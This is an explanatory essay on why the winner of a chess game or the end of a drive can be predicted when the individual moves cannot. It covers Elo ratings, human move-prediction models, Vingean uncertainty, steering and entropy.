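# Predicting the outcome when the steps are unpredictable

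## How can someone know who will win without knowing the moves?

A person can sometimes be nearly sure how a process will end while having almost no idea how it will get there. Forecasters usually try to work out each step in turn, but in these cases they don't need to. Chess is the standard example. When a beginner plays a grandmaster, neither the beginner nor most of the people watching can guess the grandmaster's moves, yet everyone is sure the grandmaster will win.

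The *path* is the full sequence of steps in a process, which in chess means every move by both players. The *outcome* is a class of end states, such as "White wins", that a vast number of paths lead to. Someone who forecasts the outcome makes no claim about which of those paths the game will take.

### Kasparov and Mr. G

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the theory of artificial intelligence, turned the chess example into a puzzle in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, plays a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky, a weak player, can guess either man's next move only by looking for the best move he can find himself, so he would guess the same move for both. Yet he believes that Kasparov is the better player. The puzzle is what this belief leads him to expect that someone without it would not. If it makes no difference to what he expects, it is only ignorance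 mistaken for knowledge.

His answer is that the difference shows up at the end of the game. The possible final positions fall into wins for Kasparov, draws, and wins for Mr. G (a resignation counts as a move that leads to a lost position). The more strongly someone believes Kasparov is better, the more probability they put on the wins for Kasparov. Suppose one spectator gives Kasparov 60%, a draw 30% and Mr. G 10%, while another gives each player 35% and a draw 30%. They may agree about every move and still disagree about the outcome, and a long enough run of games will show whose estimate was nearer. "Kasparov wins" is a vague prediction, since it covers an enormous number of final positions, but it is still a real prediction because an enormous number of other positions would refute it.

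One game settles little, because if Mr. G wins, the first spectator can fairly reply that 10% is not zero. Over many games, we can check a forecaster's *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the things a forecaster calls 60% likely, about 60% should happen. Yudkowsky points out in a companion essay, *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), that calibration alone is easy to achieve. A spectator who knows nothing can give each of a player's 37 legal moves a probability of 1/37. Exactly one of them will happen, so the spectator is perfectly calibrated but has told us nothing. A useful forecaster also has to discriminate. In Yudkowsky's example, two people take a quiz of ten yes-or-no questions. One claims 90% confidence in each answer and gets one wrong, and the other claims 80% and gets two wrong. Both are calibrated, but the first person's answers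 separate truth from falsehood better.

In the same essay, Yudkowsky uses a thought experiment to show that predicting the moves is different from predicting the result. He imagines writing down, for every position, the probability he would give to each move Kasparov might play. A computer then plays chess by choosing its moves at random with those probabilities. His predictions for each turn are the same for the computer as for Kasparov, yet he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov. A move he thought very unlikely is probably a blunder if the computer plays it, but if Kasparov plays it, he has probably seen something Yudkowsky missed.

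A spectator cannot tell who will win from a list of probabilities for each next move, even a well-calibrated one. Yudkowsky adds that this is true only because he cannot work out the probabilities of whole games. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would have no such gap between its predictions of the moves and its prediction of the result. One version of this gap was later called Vingean uncertainty, which means being less sure of an agent's actions but surer of their result because the agent is more capable than oneself.

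### The drive to the airport

Yudkowsky uses a second example to explain what the spectator knows. He is visiting a distant city, and a local friend drives him to the airport. He doesn't know the neighbourhood, so he can't predict whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on at each intersection. Yet he is confident throughout, even before he gets into the car, that they will arrive. He would make the same forecast if the friend lived in another part of the city and every turn were different.

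The passenger needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan well enough to get him there, and knows enough about this city. In general, the forecaster must know the agent's goal, its ability, and that its ability fits the surroundings.

In chess the rules define winning, but the spectator must also know who is playing which side. Yudkowsky notes in *Aiming at the Target* (2008) that someone who doesn't know which side Kasparov is playing cannot say whether White or Black will win, and that this is not the same as confidently predicting a draw. Knowing how strong Kasparov is doesn't help with that question. Predicting where a drive will end also depends on knowing the driver's goal. If a superb driver secretly wanted the passenger to miss the flight, the driver would be just as reliable at achieving that, and the passenger would be just as confident of catching the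 flight, but wrong.

We know a player's ability mostly from their record. Richard Kennaway, commenting on the 2008 essay, thought there was nothing mysterious about predicting that Kasparov will defeat ordinary masters, since his past games show that he can. This prediction relies on a *base rate*, which is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. Chess has an unusually good system for this, Elo ratings, which are numbers that turn past results into an expected score between any two players.

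Yudkowsky also proposed a more abstract measure in *Optimization* (2008), based on how many of the states a process could have ended in are at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one it reached. If n of the N possible states are that good, the agent's power is log₂(N/n) bits. An agent that hits a one-in-a-million target has exerted about 20 bits. He concedes that nobody can compute this exactly outside small, formal domains, and player ratings are much more useful for forecasting a chess match. But the measure does capture why an outcome is evidence about the agent, since random turns, for example, would almost never take a car to the airport in time for a flight.

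The fit between ability and surroundings is easy to overlook in chess because the board is the same in every game. In the airport case, Yudkowsky describes this fit as a very abstract relation between the friend and the city. A passenger who knows none of the streets can still believe that the friend knows the way. The forecast gets worse if the same friend, with the same goal and general competence, is in a foreign city without a map. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, makes a related point about chess programs. A human novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but has no such trouble with what it might do in the wider world, and knows that it will not reach out and overturn the board.

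When all three conditions hold, the forecaster can rely on *steering*, which means choosing each step based on the current situation to reach a goal. Kennaway proposed a test in which someone gets a list of turns without being told the destination, to see where they end up. If a street is closed or they miscount one intersection, the rest of the list is useless, but a driver who knows the destination can find another way there.

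Kennaway used the test to argue against Yudkowsky, who had written that one cannot even drive to the supermarket without planning. Kennaway replied that a thermostat keeps a room at its set temperature without a plan, and that he had built a simulated robot that walked over uneven terrain and hunted food particles without planning, learning or predicting anything. He seems right that a forecaster need not assume a plan, since continual correction is often enough. It would not be enough in chess, though, where a strong player may sacrifice a queen for a checkmate several moves later. A player who only corrected the latest loss would never find that sacrifice.

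### Why this is an odd way to predict

Yudkowsky contrasts the airport forecast with two more familiar methods. The first is to run a model forward from the present state. To predict the planets' positions precisely, including the effects of their small pulls on one another, one starts with all the major bodies of the Solar System and calculates their motion step by step. The second is to use a closed formula, which takes the same amount of work however far ahead one looks. For example, a coin that starts heads up and turns over once a minute shows heads after any even number of minutes and tails after any odd number, so one can tell that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without tracing each turn.

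Both methods also predict the steps in between. The planetary model gives next month's positions as well as next century's, and the rule for the coin works as well for minute 37 as for minute 100. The passenger can predict the arrival but none of the turns. More surprisingly, the passenger can do this without knowing the starting point, whereas an astronomer needs the planets' starting positions.

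This way of predicting helps only with certain systems. An opponent of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, would find it much easier to predict that the machine will win than to predict its moves or the final position. *Optimization* observes that after a hard billiards shot, there is normally no way to predict the final arrangement except by working through all the collisions. The balls have no goal to reason from.

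### Older versions of the thought

The observation is much older than the essay. James (1918), in *The Principles of Psychology*, whose preface dates from 1890, compared Romeo with iron filings. The filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever. Romeo, with a wall between him and Juliet, finds a way over it. The filings' path is fixed, and accidents decide whether they reach the magnet. With Romeo, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely". He made the same contrast between air bubbles and a frog rising from the bottom of a pail of water. If an upturned jar full of water blocks the way up, the bubbles stay lodged under it, while the frog swims back down, finds the rim and comes up outside.

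James wanted a criterion for the presence of mind. His examples also support a more modest point that is useful to a forecaster: when conditions change, the frog acts differently but the end stays the same. This is why the passenger can predict the destination without knowing about the roadworks.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the example closest to the airport drive. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes the intentional strategy, which is to treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. In his example, an Earthling and a Martian both hear a Mrs. Gardner answer the telephone. The caller is coming home within the hour with the boss for dinner, and should pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive within the hour and that two people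 will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian, a physicist of unlimited powers, makes the same prediction by calculating the motion of every particle, including the braking that prevents a collision at an intersection five miles away, and the Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian.

Dennett thought the Earthling's method captures something that an exact physical prediction leaves out, namely what would still have happened if the steps had gone differently. Suppose the Martian predicts the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker dials to order 500 shares of General Motors. If the Martian fails to see that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market, it has missed a real pattern. Dennett also noted that chess moves are partly predictable. Most positions offer very many legal moves but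 perhaps half a dozen worth considering, so a spectator who knows the goal can also tell something about the path.

The danger of this approach is that one can invent a goal to suit anything. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose it believes itself to be at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would then predict that it will stay put, and it does. But everyone already knew that it would, and chose the beliefs and desires to match. The economist Robin Hanson raised the same worry about Yudkowsky's account, since without some limit on the possible preferences, one could describe any behaviour as the pursuit of some preference. Yudkowsky replied that attributing a goal is justified only if it helps us make predictions in advance, or at least makes some outcomes more surprising than others. The claim that Kasparov is trying to win easily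 passes this test, because he could lose.

### Predictable ends without a goal

A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* raised a different objection, that an outcome can be predictable when the steps are not, even if no intelligence is involved. The reader's example was a pinball machine, where nobody can calculate the ball's path off the bumpers but everybody knows that gravity will bring it to the hole at the bottom.

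Another reader gave the best reply. Someone who knew the chances of a bounce to the left or right at every point in the machine could work out from those alone that the ball will reach the bottom. The chances of each move are not enough to predict that Kasparov will win. One must also know that he is trying to win, since the random chess machine has the same probabilities and loses. Gravity also doesn't move the ball around obstacles, so a ball trapped by a fault in the machine stays there.

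The reply draws a distinction, but the pinball forecast is still a good one. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* puts both kinds of case on one scale. He asks whether a system tends to move towards a small set of end states from a wide range of starting points, and whether it still does so after someone disturbs it. A ball in a valley meets this test because it rolls back down after being pushed up the slope. A barrier would stop the ball, but if the valley also contains a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot lifts it over. On Flint's account, the robot widens the range of disturbances under which the forecast holds, without adding a new kind of predictability.

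An outcome can be predictable even if no one wants it. The slope of the valley makes the ball's resting place predictable, roughly as the friend's goal, skill and knowledge of the streets make the passenger's arrival predictable, though the slope works within much narrower limits. Chess and a lift to the airport are easy cases because the goal is plain and the record is long. For a new technology, a war or a machine far more capable than any person, we have to ask whether anyone has these three kinds of knowledge, or whether something else can take their place.

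## How predictable are the moves of a chess game, and how predictable is its result?

Records of millions of chess games let us measure how often a good forecaster correctly predicts the next move or the result. The moves are easier to guess than they may seem to a spectator. The result is nearly certain when one player is far stronger, but in a single game between similarly strong players it can be harder to predict than a move.

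### Guessing one move

A player in the middle of a game usually has a few dozen legal moves. Yudkowsky's example had 37. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 as a deliberately low average. Someone guessing at random among 20 moves would be right 5% of the time.

Computer models do much better. Since 2020, researchers have trained neural networks on online games to predict the move a person of a given rating will play, including mistakes, rather than the best move. The first of these, Maia, used a separate network for each band of ratings. Its latest successor, Maia-3, by Monroe and colleagues, uses the current position, the seven before it and both players' ratings. They tested it on 884,049 positions from fast games on Lichess, a free chess site. The test left out the first ten moves of each game, which a model can memorise, and everything after a player's clock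 first fell below 30 seconds. Maia-3's top prediction matched the move played in 57.1% of the positions. On the same test, Maia scored 51.6%, Maia-2 (2024) 52.0%, and Allie (2025), a larger model that also searches ahead, 55.9%.

The newest result is slightly higher. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) added information about the players' clocks to a network of the same design. On games from May 2026, filtered in the same way, their model guessed 57.88% of the moves correctly and Maia-3 guessed 57.46%. When they put back the time scrambles and added games at other speeds, the figures fell to 56.79% and 55.45%.

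These models predict moves better when they have more information than the current position. In *Otter* (2026), a model given only the position predicted 47.61% of moves correctly, and the full version, which also had the clock and the earlier moves, predicted 55.23%. Players follow plans, so their last few moves help predict the next one. But Monroe and colleagues found that going back 31 positions helped no more than going back seven. Making the network bigger doesn't help much either. Their smallest main model, with 5 million parameters, reached 55.4%, and one sixteen times larger added less than two percentage points.

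A model might do better if it were tuned to one player, but the evidence is mixed. According to *Matilda* (2026), earlier researchers gained four to five percentage points by tuning Maia to individual players, but this took at least 5,000 games from each player and didn't work with about 1,000. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), tuning Maia-2 to individuals raised its average accuracy by only 0.5%. Even the best possible model would score far below 100%, because the same amateur won't always play the same move in the same position, according to *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025).

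To predict a strong player's move, one might instead consult an engine, a program that looks for the best move. But a position can have more than one best move. University at Buffalo's *Model Structure and Principles, continued*, a set of course notes on a model for detecting cheats, puts such ties at 8–10% of positions. When two moves tied in the games behind the model, people played the one that the engine listed first 58% of the time, rather than the 50% one would expect. The notes' explanation is that the second move had generally looked worse earlier in the search, before the engine had looked far enough ahead to find its merits. An engine's earlier evaluations can therefore predict a human's move better than its final evaluation does.

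### Guessing a whole game

A guesser who is right 57.1% of the time does well on a single move, but the chance of guessing every move in a sequence falls quickly as the sequence gets longer. If each guess succeeds independently at that rate, the chance of guessing the next five moves by each side is 0.571¹⁰, or about 1 in 270. The chance is about 1 in 74,000 for ten moves by each side, and about 1 in 30 billion billion for a game of 40 moves by each side.

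Treating the guesses as independent is a simplification, because some stretches of a game are easy to guess, such as a well-known opening or a series of forced recaptures, and others are much harder than average. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact rate. Even a guesser who was right 90% of the time, far beyond any current model, would get all 80 moves right only about once in 4,600 games.

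Chess moves are also hard to predict because there are so many possible games. Popular Science's *FYI* (2010) counts 400 possible positions after each player has moved once, nearly 200,000 possible games after two moves each, and about 120 million after three. For complete games, The Spectator's *It's a knockout* (2024) cites the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1949 estimate of at least 10¹²⁰. Shannon assumed about 1,000 possibilities for each pair of moves, one by each side, and a typical game of 40 pairs, which gives 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰. No two people would play most of those games, so the figure exaggerates how hard it is to predict moves. The models' accuracy is a better measure because it is based only on games that people did play.

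### From ratings to an expected score

To forecast the result, we can ignore all of this and look at the two players' Elo ratings. The difference between them gives the *expected score*, the average points per game with a win counted as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If a player is rated D points above the opponent, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Only the rating difference, D, matters, so a player rated 1950 should do as well against one rated 1750 as a 2700 does against a 2500. The ratio of the stronger player's expected points to the weaker player's is 10^(D/400), so every extra 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten. The ratio is 1 to 1 between equally rated players, 10 to 1 at a gap of 400 and 100 to 1 at a gap of 800.

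The expected score is easy to mistake for the chance of winning, but it also counts each draw as half a point. A player with an expected score of 0.91 might win 85 of 100 games, draw 12 and lose 3, which makes 85 + 6 = 91 points. The total would be the same with 91 wins and 9 losses, or with 82 wins and 18 draws. The formula doesn't distinguish between these records, even though they differ in how often the player loses. For this reason, the teacher of a University at Buffalo course tries to say "points expectation" instead of "win probability".

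We need data to separate wins from draws. Milvang (2024) fitted a model to 7.67 million tournament games played between 2016 and 2023 in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*. The last three columns of this table come from running his published code for two players whose ratings average 2000, and averaging over who has White.

| Rating gap | Expected score (Elo formula) | Favourite wins | Draw | Favourite loses |
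|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 | 46.5% | 33.4% | 20.1% |
| 200 | 0.76 | 61.7% | 26.4% | 11.9% |
| 400 | 0.91 | 84.7% | 11.5% | 3.8% |
| 800 | 0.99 | 98.5% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

The last row is an extrapolation, because it goes beyond the rating gaps that Milvang checked against his data. More surprisingly, the first row shows that a 100-point favourite wins fewer than half of the games, so a spectator who always picks the favourite to win will be right less often than Maia-3 is when it predicts a move. The comparison is a little unfair, because a game has only three possible results while a player may have dozens of moves to choose from, but it shows that the result is not always easier to predict than a move.

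The split also depends on how strong the players are. *Predicting the Outcome of Chess Games*, an analysis published on Lichess in February 2026, looked at ten years of slow games between players rated 2500 or more. It found that the Elo formula fits better with 35 points added to White's rating for moving first, which gives White an expected score of about 0.55 against an equal opponent. Players rated around 2600 drew about 60% of their games with each other, and players rated 2750 drew about 67%. The draw rate fell as the rating gap grew, but mainly when the stronger player had White. When the stronger player had Black, the draw rate stayed about the same as between equals, up to a gap of about 100 points.

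In the analysis's example, White is rated 2600 and Black 2550. With the 35 points added, White is 85 points ahead and has an expected score of 0.62. The draw rate for players of this strength, reduced a little for the gap, is 52.8%. Draws therefore contribute 0.264 to White's expected score and wins contribute the rest, so White wins 35.6% of the time and loses 11.6%. A draw is the most likely result even though White is the favourite.

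### How well does the formula fit?

The Elo formula assumes that every player's form varies by the same amount from game to game, and it does not account for draws. Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* calls the formula restrictive for these reasons but describes its approximations as fairly reasonable. For a long time, though, favourites in real tournaments scored well below what the formula predicts.

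Sonas (2024), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, compared the scores the rating formula predicts with the results of five years of games rated by FIDE, the international chess federation. Favourites with a 200-point advantage should have scored 76% but scored 68%, and those with a 500-point advantage should have scored about 95% but scored about 85%. Sonas, a statistician who advises FIDE, first suspected that the favourites were playing badly, then that the formula was wrong, and finally decided that the ratings were too spread out. Players near 1000 and players near 2000 are rated about 1,000 points apart, but their results against the same opponents suggested a gap of barely 600 points.

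He mostly blamed how newcomers got their first ratings. Many young players entered the system with ratings that were too low and took points from established opponents, who then became underrated themselves and took points from others. In March 2024 FIDE changed how it calculates first ratings and raised existing ratings below 2000, with larger increases for lower ratings, so 1000 became 1400 and 1500 became 1700. In Sonas's simulations these changes removed about two-thirds of the favourites' shortfall. Milvang had already adjusted the old ratings in a similar way, which partly explains why his table agrees so closely with the formula.

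The error was in the measurement of the players' strength. A forecaster can use a curve with the right shape and still get the wrong forecast if the ratings that go into it are wrong. The correction was possible only because there were millions of results to check the ratings against.

### Very large gaps

Games between a grandmaster and a beginner lie at the far end of the curve, where games are few and upsets are rare. Sonas looked at all games with a rating gap of at least 412 points in which the stronger player was rated between 2400 and 2799, roughly the level of international masters and grandmasters. These players scored more than 95% in 2010 and 2011, when the formula gave 96.1%. Their score fell to 94.2% in 2016 and 2017 and to 92.1% in 2022 and 2023, as the ratings drifted further apart.

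He also counted 199 games between January 2022 and April 2023 in which players rated 2600 to 2799 met opponents rated below 2000. Friedel (2025) reports in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* that the stronger players scored 192 points out of 199, or 96.5%. They could have dropped the other seven points through anything from seven losses to fourteen draws. By the formula, a favourite should drop about 3% of the points at a gap of 600 and 1% at a gap of 800. *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* explains that FIDE's table rounds the expected score up to 100% once the gap passes 735 points. The grandmasters dropped 3.5%, even though all their opponents were at least 600 points weaker and many must have been weaker still.

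A spectator who expected the grandmaster to score nearly every point was right, and an error of two or three percentage points hardly matters to someone watching a single game. But anyone who used the Elo formula to estimate how often the favourite fails would have been wrong by a factor of two or three. When FIDE began applying the full rating gap to its highest-rated players in October 2025, the Polish grandmaster Bartłomiej Macieja argued in *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points* that the formula consistently underestimates the weaker player's chances when the gap is very large. The 199 games support his claim, although they date from before the 2024 correction, and some of those opponents were surely better than their ratings.

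Regan (2015), in the lecture *Skill Assessment Versus Prediction in Game Play and Cheating Detection*, puts a typical adult beginner at 600 and a grandmaster at about 2500. For a gap of 1,900 points, the rating formula predicts that the beginner will score one point in about 56,000 games. I would trust the prediction that the beginner will almost never score, but not the figure of 56,000. With a gap this large, the beginner's few points would probably come from things the formula leaves out, such as the grandmaster falling ill or forgetting the clock.

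### Many games

Even a small advantage in each game makes a player very likely to win a long enough match. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that no game can end in a draw and that a player rated 100 points higher wins each game with a probability of 64%. The underdog then wins a single game 36% of the time. The favourite wins the majority of an 11-game match about 83% of the time, and of a 101-game match about 99.8% of the time. Adding two games to such a match makes its winner easier to predict, even though it makes the complete list of moves harder to guess.

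The 99.8% figure assumes that the games are independent, so that losing one doesn't make a player weaker in the next, and that the favourite's 64% chance of winning each game is correct. Playing more games averages out luck but doesn't correct a mistaken rating. If the favourite were really only 35 points stronger, the chance of winning each game would be about 55%, and the chance of winning a majority of 101 games would be about 84%. The 99.8% forecast would then have understated the favourite's risk of losing by a factor of about 80.

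### When the players are equal

At the other extreme, two players with the same rating each have an expected score of 0.5. Top tournaments come close to this. *Predicting the Winner of Tournaments* used the same model as the Lichess study to simulate the 2026 tournament at Wijk aan Zee thousands of times. The favourite, Vincent Keymer, had a 16% chance of finishing clear first, and the eventual winner, Nodirbek Abdusattorov, had a 6% chance. Across two years of elite tournaments, the model predicted the winner correctly about 20% of the time.

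The same model was much better at predicting how many points each player would score. Over nine rounds, its average error was about 0.61 points, and three-quarters of the players finished within 1.1 points of the forecast. Half a point can separate first place from third, so a forecast can be close on every player's score and still be wrong about the winner.

A forecaster who can also see the board has more information. Dziwniel and Lu trained a smaller version of their network to predict the result as well as the next move. On about 1.5 million positions from online games, it predicted the move correctly 56.2% of the time and the result (win, draw or loss) 64.9% of the time. Some of those positions came late in the game, when one side may already have been winning, so the 64.9% is weak evidence of how well anyone could predict the result before the first move.

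When two players are equally strong, it is sometimes safer to predict a draw than a winner, but how safe depends on the level of play. *How likely are you to win a game of chess?* reports 70,885 draws in two million online games, or about 3.5%. In Milvang's tournament data, the draw rate rises from 22% when the players' average rating is 1800 to 40% when it is 2400, and the Lichess study's draw rates of 60% and 67% continue the rise. Stronger players make fewer losing mistakes, and without one a balanced position tends to stay balanced.

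When two of the best engines play from the standard starting position with plenty of computing time, they nearly always draw, so a spectator who can't follow either program's reasoning can still predict the result. To avoid a long series of draws, organisers of engine tournaments often start games from openings that favour one side. Engines do beat each other from these positions. Monroe and colleagues report that Leela Chess Zero, an engine using their network design, beat Stockfish, the usual champion, in the final of a 32-engine knockout cup, and also won two larger tournaments in which Stockfish was usually its main rival. Predicting a draw between engines therefore requires knowing the starting position as well as the players.

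## Why can the result be more certain than any single move?

A chess player rated 800 points above their opponent wins about 98.5% of games, yet even the best models of human play mispredict at least 30% of moves. A little of this difference arises because a game has fewer possible results than a typical position has possible moves. Much more of it arises because small advantages add up and good players recover when something goes wrong. A forecaster can also have a belief about the result that doesn't follow from any of their beliefs about single moves.

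### Many paths, one outcome

Anyone who has the full list of moves in a game can work out who won, so nobody can be more uncertain about the winner than about the full list. Knowing only the winner isn't enough to recover the moves. Information theory measures uncertainty with *entropy*, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a single toss of a fair coin. If X determines another quantity f(X), the entropy of f(X) is at most the entropy of X, because each value of X gives only one value of f(X), which several values of X may share.

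Three tosses of a fair coin have eight equally likely sequences, so there are three bits of uncertainty about the exact sequence. There is only one bit of uncertainty about whether heads or tails comes up more often, because four sequences lead to each answer.

That one bit is still the most uncertainty a yes-or-no question can have, so anyone who bets on the answer has an even chance of losing. The other two bits are gone because the question ignores the details. The rule also compares the outcome with the whole path, not with one move, and a forced recapture is much easier to predict than the result of a game between equals. When the players' ratings differ by 100 points, the win, draw and loss rates in Milvang's model give the result an entropy of about 1.5 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three possible results. When they differ by 800 points, the entropy is about 0.12 bits. The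 rules allow the same games in both cases, so the number of paths cannot explain the drop.

A forecast can also be nearly certain because the predicted outcome covers almost every possibility. One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* made this point about the claim that nature "maximises" entropy. The reader wrote, "You know nothing," of someone who is 99.9999% sure that a system will end up in a class containing 99.9999% of its possible states. The forecast that Kasparov will win is different because he doesn't win in many of the possible games, so a spectator must know something about the players to be 98% sure of it.

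### Small advantages add up

Suppose that two players compete for points, that the favourite wins each point with a probability of 0.55, and that the first to lead by 20 points wins the contest. The favourite's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + (0.45/0.55)²⁰) ≈ 0.982.

Swapping the winner of every point turns any sequence that ends with the favourite 20 ahead into one that ends with the underdog 20 ahead. The favourite wins 20 more points than the underdog in the original and 20 fewer in the mirror image, so the original is (0.55/0.45)²⁰, or about 55, times as likely, however long the sequence is. Every sequence the favourite wins has such a mirror image, so the favourite's odds of winning the whole contest are also about 55 to 1.

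An average contest lasts about 193 points, and the favourite loses about 87 of them. The best way to predict the next point is to name the favourite every time, which is wrong 45% of the time. The most likely single sequence is 20 points in a row for the favourite, which happens about once in 156,000 contests. A favourite who has fallen ten points behind still has an 87% chance of winning the contest, because their chance of winning each point remains 55%.

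The result depends on the size of the advantage and how long it has to take effect, as these figures from the same formula show.

| Lead needed to win | Favourite's chance with 55% of points | Favourite's chance with 51% of points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 51% |
| 5 | 73% | 55% |
| 10 | 88% | 60% |
| 20 | 98.2% | 69% |
| 40 | 99.97% | 83% |

Ribeiro, Mendes and colleagues (2012), in *Move-by-move dynamics of the advantage in chess matches reveals population-level learning*, looked for something similar in 73,444 high-level chess games, using an engine to estimate White's advantage in pawns after every move. To illustrate the effect of skill, they used a simple model in which each move changes the advantage by a fixed amount, reflecting the difference between the players, plus a random amount. The fixed amounts add up in proportion to the number of moves. The random amounts partly cancel,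 so their total typically grows only with the square root of that number. If the fixed amount is a tenth of a typical random swing, skill and luck have had equal effects after 100 moves, and after 400 moves the effect of skill is twice that of luck.

Real chess games fit the 55% model only loosely. If luck alone moved the advantage, its variance across games would grow in proportion to the number of moves, and if differences in skill dominated, it would grow with the square of that number. Ribeiro and colleagues found that in drawn games it grew as the number of moves to the power 1.49, about halfway between the two. Successive changes in the advantage also tended to reverse each other, whereas the points in the model are independent. In long games that somebody won, the advantage behaved much as it did in draws until the last few moves, when it swung violently. A chess game therefore looks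 more like a balance that suddenly breaks than a steady climb to a lead of 20. The stronger player's small advantages may matter mostly because they make the opponent's position more likely to collapse.

### Steering corrects errors

In the 55% model, the favourite's chance of winning the next point is the same whatever the score. A driver on the way to the airport, by contrast, adjusts to what happens. If a road is closed, the driver takes another route and arrives only a few minutes later.

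Suppose a boat is meant to follow a straight line, but gusts of wind push it one metre to the left or right at random every minute. If nobody steers, its distance from the line tends to grow. The boat is typically 10 metres off after 100 minutes and 100 metres off after 10,000 minutes, about a week. If a helmsman removes half of the current error every minute, the typical error settles at about 1.15 metres and is no larger after a week than after ten minutes.

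Steering shifts uncertainty from the boat's position to the helmsman's actions. The outcome is predictable because the helmsman keeps correcting for where the last gusts have pushed the boat. Those corrections depend on the wind, so someone on shore who can't forecast the gusts can't forecast the rudder's movements either.

Kennaway said much the same about his thermostat in a comment on *Belief in Intelligence*. If he sets it to 20°C, he can predict the room's temperature for the indefinite future, but he can't predict when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. He argued that this is because a control system adjusts its actions to produce the result. One can recognise such a system without knowing how it works if the result stays the same while the actions vary. His other example was a meeting that some readers had arranged online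 for the previous Saturday. He didn't know where they had been beforehand or how they had travelled, but he predicted that most of those who had said they would come had been there.

Correction has limits. The helmsman can't hold the line if a storm pushes the boat away faster than the rudder can bring it back, and steering can't help once the boat has sunk. In chess, the main disturbance is an opponent working towards the opposite result. A grandmaster can answer almost anything a beginner tries, so the beginner's moves change the path of the game but hardly ever its outcome. Another grandmaster's threats are much harder to answer.

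### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

The boat and the 55% model are simple enough that anyone can work out the outcome from the probabilities of each step. This doesn't work with a strong chess player. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about mathematics and AI, explains why using RandomBlue, a version of Yudkowsky's random chess machine. RandomBlue draws each move from the probabilities that a person playing against Deep Blue would give to Deep Blue's moves. The person gives the same probabilities to both programs' moves, but expects to beat only RandomBlue.

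A numerical example shows why a surprising move means opposite things from the two programs. Suppose Deep Blue could sacrifice its queen, and the person can see no reason for it. They think there is a 2% chance that the sacrifice wins through some line they have missed, and a 98% chance that it is a blunder. Deep Blue will certainly play the move if it wins, but perhaps only once in a thousand times if it is a blunder. The person should therefore expect the sacrifice with a probability of 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%. If Deep Blue then plays it, the chance that it wins rises from 2% to about 95%, because nearly all of that 2.1% came from the case in which the sacrifice works.

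RandomBlue also plays the sacrifice 2.1% of the time, but its choice depends only on a random number. The chance that the sacrifice works therefore stays at 2%, and RandomBlue has probably lost its queen for nothing. Seeing the sacrifice should make us expect a win more strongly if the player is Deep Blue, but less strongly if it is RandomBlue.

Arbital attributes the difference to how Deep Blue chooses its moves. Deep Blue plays a move only if it has judged it better than all the others, so a move that looked poor to the opponent must have hidden merits. The choice is also evidence about the moves Deep Blue didn't play. If it ignores a pawn that seems free to take, the pawn is probably bait.

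Something close to RandomBlue exists. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Allie to predict people's moves. Several versions of Allie, along with the older Maia, then played 7,483 fast games against 2,412 people on Lichess. One version picked its moves at random, using the probabilities Allie predicted for a player of the opponent's strength. It played about as well as opponents rated below 2100, but scored only 11.1% against players rated above 2400. Against those rated around 2500, it performed like a player rated 2136.

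Another version looked ahead before it moved, for longer in positions where a person would think longer. Against the 2500-rated players it performed at 2528, almost 400 points higher than the version that didn't look ahead. But it correctly predicted 55.9% of human moves, only slightly more than the other version's 55.7%. This comparison exaggerates the contrast a little, because the percentages are averages over players of all levels and looking ahead helped more in predicting the moves of players above 2300. Even so, programs that predict moves almost equally well can differ greatly in how often they win.

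RandomBlue was weak partly because it picked its moves at random. When Zhang and colleagues had the model always play its top guess for a 2500-rated player, it performed at 2260 against the same opponents, which was better than the random version but still far below the opponents' level. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained on game records can sometimes outplay everyone in those records if it strongly favours its most likely moves. That may be because players tend to agree on good moves and make different mistakes. RandomBlue loses this benefit whenever it draws an unlikely move. The rest of its weakness comes from gaps in the knowledge behind its probabilities, which no method of choosing moves can fix.

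### The part played by limited computing power

The person playing Deep Blue can see the whole board, so they have all the information about the position that Deep Blue has, but they can't work out what follows from it. A reasoner who knew everything that followed from its beliefs would be *logically omniscient*. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes such a reasoner, Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his mind. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows what any series of button presses will do.

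If Alexei watched chess, he would know whether the queen sacrifice worked. He would never give it a 2% chance, so he would no longer expect the same of Deep Blue as of a program that plays the sacrifice 2.1% of the time. His beliefs about the moves would already include the result. An ordinary spectator cannot follow every possible move through every possible game, so they have to predict the result from the player's goal and record.

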